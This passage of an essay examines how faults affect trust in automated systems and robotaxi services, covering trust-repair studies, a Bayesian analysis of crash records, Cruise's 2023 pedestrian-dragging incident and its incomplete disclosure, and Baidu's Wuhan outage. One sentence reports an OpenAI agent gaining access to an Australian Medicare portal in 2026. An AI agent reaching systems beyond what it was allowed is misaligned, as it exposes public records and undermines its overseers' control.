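Participants in the forecasting experiments had time and could easily rely on their own judgment instead, while those in the corridor with the robot had little time and little confidence about what to do. A remote operator may likewise take cars out of service after a small mistake on a quiet afternoon, but accept whatever the cars propose during a citywide power cut.

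### Repairing trust

Explaining a fault can restore operators' trust without improving the system. In Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments, knowing why an automated aid might err increased trust and reliance even when neither was warranted. A useful explanation tells the operator when to expect the fault. A nurse who is told "the glucose sensor reads too high for an hour after the patient lies on it" can check the patient's position, whereas "the sensor is sometimes affected by external factors" only makes the fault seem less alarming.

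Apologies have had mixed results. In *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021) had a software agent give participants bad advice during a simulated military search. Trust recovered significantly only when the agent's apology expressed regret, and recovered more when the apology also included an explanation. Timing may also matter. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) found that a simulated robot's apology or promise worked better just before the person next had to decide whether to follow the robot than immediately after its mistake.

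The benefit of trying to repair trust may not last through repeated failures. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot that made several mistakes. After three mistakes, none of these fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. This seems reasonable, since a promise to improve is less believable each time the robot breaks it.

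Giving people some control over an algorithm's output can make them much more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants forecast students' performance. About a third chose to use an imperfect model when they could not change its forecasts, but about three-quarters did when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. A hospital could let nurses adjust a pump's proposed dose within a narrow range, but it would have to check whether their changes helped. A system that has to act within a second or two leaves no time for this kind of control.

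The best remedy is to repair the fault and let operators see evidence that the repair worked. They could watch the system work without depending on it, so distrust would no longer keep them from learning that it has improved. For instance, the pump could display the dose it would give while the nurse continues to set the real one, and a clinician could check the pump's proposed doses.

The hospital needs about 600 proposed doses with no dangerous mistakes to show with 95 per cent confidence, using the rule of three, that the pump makes such mistakes less often than the nurse's 1 in 200. A ward with 20 pumps that each propose six doses a day would collect these in five days. The test should include the conditions that caused the original fault, or it could show only that the pump works well under easy conditions.

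Operators also need a reason to believe the evidence. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) proposes basing trust on independent oversight, because people may trust systems that do not deserve it. A hospital engineer who confirms a pump's repair, for example, has less stake in the result than the manufacturer. Lee and See likewise advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, for instance by showing operators how a system's past performance varied with the situation.

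### From students to professionals

Most of these experiments used students or other novices, who faced little danger and worked with an unfamiliar system for a few hours at most. After a fault, professionals' trust could fall further than novices' because they have more to lose, or less far because they have seen the system work well for years. In research that Lee and See describe, pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did, probably because the pilots were used to it.

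Professionals can also intervene in automation without switching it off. British railway signallers work with a system that sets train routes automatically. They rarely switch it off completely, but they often set a route themselves before it can act, or disable it on one section of track. Among signallers observed at four control centres, those who intervened least were more likely to say they understood how the system worked. Understanding may have made them more willing to leave it alone, or they may have come to understand it by watching it work.

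Evidence from air traffic control also suggests that experienced operators can tolerate many false alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 warnings that two aircraft might come too close. About 45 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts overall, but the study found no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or responded more slowly. They often changed an aircraft's course before the warning sounded, so they were tracking the traffic themselves and not relying on the alert alone.

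Hospital staff often have less information for telling true warnings from false ones. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of the alerts. Many of these overrides may have been justified, because the software often warns about combinations that a doctor has chosen deliberately. But a doctor who dismisses dozens of irrelevant warnings a day can easily dismiss an important one too. No single fault has destroyed trust in that case, so explaining or apologising for any one warning would do little to restore it, and the hospital would need to remove the irrelevant warnings.

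## How one incident can cost a company its permission and the public's confidence

An operator who works with a system every day can watch it recover after a fault, but passengers and regulators depend mostly on the news and on what the company tells them. A regulator can also withdraw permission for the whole service. Single faults have stopped autonomous services, and whether a service came back has also depended on how honestly the company reported the fault and whether its owners would keep funding it.

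### The single-fault argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A serious fault is vivid, so people remember it and give it more weight than years of uneventful service.
2. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one car's failure shows how the others would behave.
3. The regulator can stop the whole fleet at once.
4. Therefore one fault can end a service.

The second premise is largely right. A taxi driver running over a pedestrian reveals little about other taxi drivers. But if a robotaxi's software causes the accident, every car with that software would probably do the same in the same circumstances. The premise does not hold for a fault in one car, such as a dirty lens. Shared software also helps a company recover, because one update can fix the fault in every car.

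California's DMV can suspend a permit immediately and with no set time limit if it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). It can also impose a narrower restriction, as it did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars only from freeways.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that one fault can suspend a service. The service ends permanently only if the regulator refuses to let it resume, or if the company runs out of money or customers during the suspension.

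### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The main support for the first premise is the asymmetry principle of the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He reasoned that a bad event is usually a definite incident, whereas a year without accidents gives people nothing to notice. People also give bad events more weight and find bad news more believable. Distrust sustains itself, as it does among operators who switch a system off, and it affects how people interpret later events.

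Slovic described a study in which 103 college students rated how strongly 45 imaginary news events about a local nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers. The bad events had much larger effects than the good ones. The only good event that raised trust substantially was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant. So a credible power to stop a service may help the public trust it.

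The students were rating imaginary events, and the bad events were more informative than the good ones. A cover-up shows a lot about a plant's managers, but even a badly run plant has many quiet years, so one more shows little.

Later researchers found the asymmetry again but questioned how general it is. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Negative events affected respondents' trust more than positive ones. The researchers also considered the role of existing beliefs, since someone who already dislikes a technology may give bad news more weight because it confirms that view. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, in which both the type of news and people's initial trust mattered. A company with a good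 reputation may therefore lose less trust after a fault than an unfamiliar one.

### When lost confidence is justified

Some of the asymmetry is simply good reasoning. Suppose a regulator is 95 per cent confident that a new driving system crashes once per 100 million miles, but has a 5 per cent suspicion that it crashes once per million. Bayes' rule shows how the evidence should change that suspicion:

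odds after = odds before × (chance of this record if the system is dangerous ÷ chance if it is safe)

The prior odds that the system is dangerous are 5 to 95. If crashes happen at random at a steady rate, the chance of exactly one crash in the first million miles is about 0.37 for a dangerous system and 0.0099 for a safe one. That result is therefore about 37 times as likely if the system is dangerous, which raises the probability that it is dangerous from 5 per cent to about 66 per cent.

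The chance of exactly one crash in five million miles is about 0.034 for a dangerous system and 0.048 for a safe one. One crash over that distance therefore slightly lowers the probability that the system is dangerous, to about 3.6 per cent, because a dangerous system would probably have crashed several times by then.

| Record | Suspicion that the system is dangerous |
|---|---|
| No miles yet | 5% |
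| 1 million miles, no crash | 1.9% |
| 1 million miles, one crash | 66% |
| 5 million miles, no crash | 0.04% |
| 5 million miles, one crash | 3.6% |

A crash in the first million miles raises even an unbiased regulator's suspicion much more than a million miles without a crash lowers it. The system would then need about 3.7 million more miles without a crash to bring the suspicion back down to 5 per cent. A suspended fleet can collect those miles only if the regulator lets it drive with safety drivers, whose interventions make the record harder to interpret.

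The calculation also assumes that the company reports every crash. If the company reports one crash over the five million miles but hides another, the suspicion should be about 79 per cent instead of 3.6 per cent. A regulator that catches a company leaving out important facts therefore has good reason to doubt the rest of its record, including the uneventful miles.

Investigators can also learn things from a single crash that a crash count doesn't show. If they find that the software followed a dangerous rule, they know what every car running that software would do in the same situation, even if the situation is rare.

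### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), had charged for driverless rides in San Francisco since June 2022. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi hit her at about 30 kilometres an hour, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 6 metres with her underneath.

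Cruise (2024) later published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise had hired. Exponent explained the second movement roughly as follows:

1. The robotaxi lost track of the woman as she fell. Just before the impact, its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg.
2. The software wrongly concluded that the collision was on the side of the car.
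3. It therefore chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop, its response to a more severe collision.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map hid this, so it set off again less than a tenth of a second after stopping.
5. One rear wheel then turned differently from the others. The car treated this as a malfunction and stopped.

The layer that ended the dragging monitored the car's own health and had not detected a person. Less than nine seconds passed between first contact and the final stop, which left little time for a remote assistant to help.

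Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact either. But an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

### What Cruise told regulators

An engineer told colleagues about the second movement at 3:45 a.m., and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise began briefing officials later that morning. The company planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and answer questions. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging.

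| Authority | What it learned on 3 October | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | They saw the full video and discussed the dragging | |
| NHTSA | It attended a call where the video failed, then received a copy the same day | Cruise's first two written reports left out the dragging, and its 30-day report included it |
| California DMV | It says that the video it saw ended at the first stop; Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise tried to play all of it | It received the full video on 13 October |
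| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | It had a phone call that did not mention the dragging; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered the video | It received the full video on 19 October |

According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. They told reporters about the Nissan, but kept showing them a video that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman, even after the full video was available. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension that followed a "self-inflicted wound".

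Quinn Emanuel did not find that employees intended to mislead regulators. It noted that a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would probably not have sent the full video to NHTSA on the same day. But the firm did not interview the regulators. Some of its evidence was also less favourable to Cruise, including signs that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions.

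In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California later announced that Cruise had accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years on condition that Cruise cooperate and improve its safety compliance.

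### The cost of the fault and the cost of the silence

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds: the cars were not safe for the public, because they might respond dangerously after hitting a pedestrian, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the second movement. The regulations list these grounds separately, so the DMV could probably have suspended the permits on the first ground alone.

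The payments are easier to separate:

| Payment | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the woman | $8 million | The injury |
| NHTSA penalty | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal criminal fine | $500,000 | The false record |
| CPUC penalty | $112,500 | 15 days of withholding information, at $7,500 a day |

The settlement figure comes from SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024), and Carrier Management (2024) explains the CPUC's calculation. All three penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were for poor disclosure. NHTSA also required Cruise to report its mileage, software updates and traffic violations, and to meet with the agency every quarter.

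If Cruise had told regulators everything on 3 October, it would still have had to fix the fault, but it might have done so within weeks. By 2 November, when it filed a recall of 950 driving systems, it had developed a software update that it said would have kept the car still. A regulator might have accepted a pause until every car had the update.

After an earlier incident between a Cruise robotaxi and a fire truck, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, according to InsideEVs. This response was milder than the later suspension, perhaps because there was no dispute over disclosure, but the October accident also caused a much more severe injury and followed other problems. The headline of *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state* (Hull and Welch, 2023) places the suspension after "a series of high-profile accidents".

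Cruise's silence also increased the danger to the public. For ten days the DMV did not have the full video, so it could not act as a layer of protection against the hazard Cruise had left out of its account. During that time, other Cruise cars with the same flaw continued to carry passengers.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI delayed telling the Australian government. Even if an agent does no damage, the government needs to know quickly so that it can check the portal's records and close the security gap.

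### Why General Motors withdrew

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, 14 months after the accident. GM (2024) blamed the time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market, and did not mention the accident. It expected the restructuring to cut spending by more than $1 billion a year.

Companies prefer to describe a withdrawal as a financial decision, and Cruise's finances were poor enough to make this plausible. It had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* described the market as costly and "full of reputational pitfalls".

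The two explanations overlap. The suspension stopped Cruise from earning money from driverless rides in California and gave competitors time to expand. Within two months, Cruise had cut 24 per cent of its workforce and lost much of its senior leadership. It might have survived this if it had been profitable, but as an unprofitable company it might have lost GM's support even without the accident. The accident and its handling probably hastened the end of Cruise's robotaxi service, but they cannot be shown to be the only cause.

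### The Wuhan outage

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the streets of Wuhan. The outage stranded passengers, some of them in fast-moving traffic, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). Local police said the likely cause was a system fault.

Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg reported the government's response in *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, published in The Straits Times. Three national agencies called a meeting with officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their safety. China stopped issuing new licences to Baidu and its rivals, so no company could add cars, start a new test project or enter another city. Baidu also had to suspend its service in Wuhan. Its rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their existing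 services were running normally.

Shared software cannot justify freezing the rivals' permits, because they do not run Baidu's software. But Baidu had not explained the outage, so the regulators may have been unable to rule out a weakness that other companies shared, such as a common supplier or the lack of a plan for restarting a stranded fleet. A short freeze on expansion was a cautious way to find out, since it let working services continue. It still delayed the rivals' expansion because of a fault that may have had nothing to do with them.

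Some cities were issuing licences again by 23 July, after regulators completed their review in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to another company, Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Since early July, people in Wuhan had posted videos of Baidu's cars back on the streets, some with safety drivers.

Neither Baidu nor the government had publicly explained the cause by then. Regulators may have known it and had good reasons to reopen the industry. But without an explanation, passengers could not judge those reasons, and other companies could not check their own systems for the same fault. The decision to restore permission is therefore weak evidence that Baidu had fixed the problem, especially because the government also wants China to lead in this technology.

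A company can also lose its permission without any fault. In 2024 people in Wuhan protested that Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs, and regulators froze approvals for several months to calm the protesters.

### Surveys before and after incidents

The American Automobile Association regularly asks about 1,000 adults in the United States whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The share of drivers who said yes rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018, the month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The rise was probably real, because two samples of this size would usually differ by no more than about 4 points by chance.

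The survey cannot show that Uber's crash caused all of the rise in fear, because a Tesla driver using the company's driver-assistance system also died in a crash that month. The new level was not unusual either, since 78 per cent had said they were afraid in early 2017. In January 2019, ten months after the Tempe crash, the figure was still 71 per cent. Most people had been afraid all along, so the figures from late 2017 onwards could mislead if read alone, by suggesting that one crash had done lasting damage to a trusting public.

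The Cruise accident had no such effect. The share of people who were afraid was 68 per cent in January 2023 and 66 per cent in January 2024, three months after the accident, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A much larger change, from 55 to 68 per cent, came the year before the accident. These later surveys let people say that they were unsure, so their figures are not comparable with those from 2017 to 2019.

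A national survey could miss a large change in San Francisco, where people encountered Cruise's cars. It also measures attitudes rather than ridership. Sataua reports that after the freeway incidents of 2026, Waymo said it was still providing more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. Many customers continued to rely on the service, but that does not show that the wider public trusted it.

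### Services that survived

Waymo and Baidu both stayed in business after faults that affected many cars:

| | Cruise, 2023 | Baidu, 2026 | Waymo on freeways, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known harm | One severe injury | Stranded passengers and blocked traffic | No injuries or collisions in the autumn incidents, according to Waymo |
| Disclosure | Cruise left the dragging out of briefings and reports | Nobody had published the cause by late July | Waymo described the faults in public recall reports |
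| Restriction | All driverless service in California | New permits for all companies, and Baidu's service in Wuhan | Driverless freeway driving |
| Outcome | GM ended the robotaxi business | Licensing resumed within four months | Service continued on surface streets |

Severity cannot fully explain the difference. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, but the aircraft returned to service in the United States after about 20 months. Airlines had already bought hundreds of the aircraft and had few quick alternatives, whereas Cruise's passengers could take a taxi.

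Frank disclosure probably helps a company regain permission, but Baidu's return suggests that it isn't always necessary. Disclosure matters more where a regulator relies on the company's own reports and has to justify its decisions in public. Financial support also differed, since GM was losing money on Cruise and had a profitable car business to focus on instead. With so few cases and so many differences between them, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

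The Waymo case also depended on freeway driving being separable from the rest of the service. Freeways have clear boundaries, and Waymo had a long record on other streets. Cruise's fault could have occurred after a collision on almost any street, so keeping its cars off particular roads would not have contained it.

Bryan Reimer, an automated-vehicle researcher, told Sataua that companies could earn more trust by being open about their cars' limits, including how much the cars depend on remote staff. This would also give the regulator a clearer idea of which roads to close to the cars after a fault.
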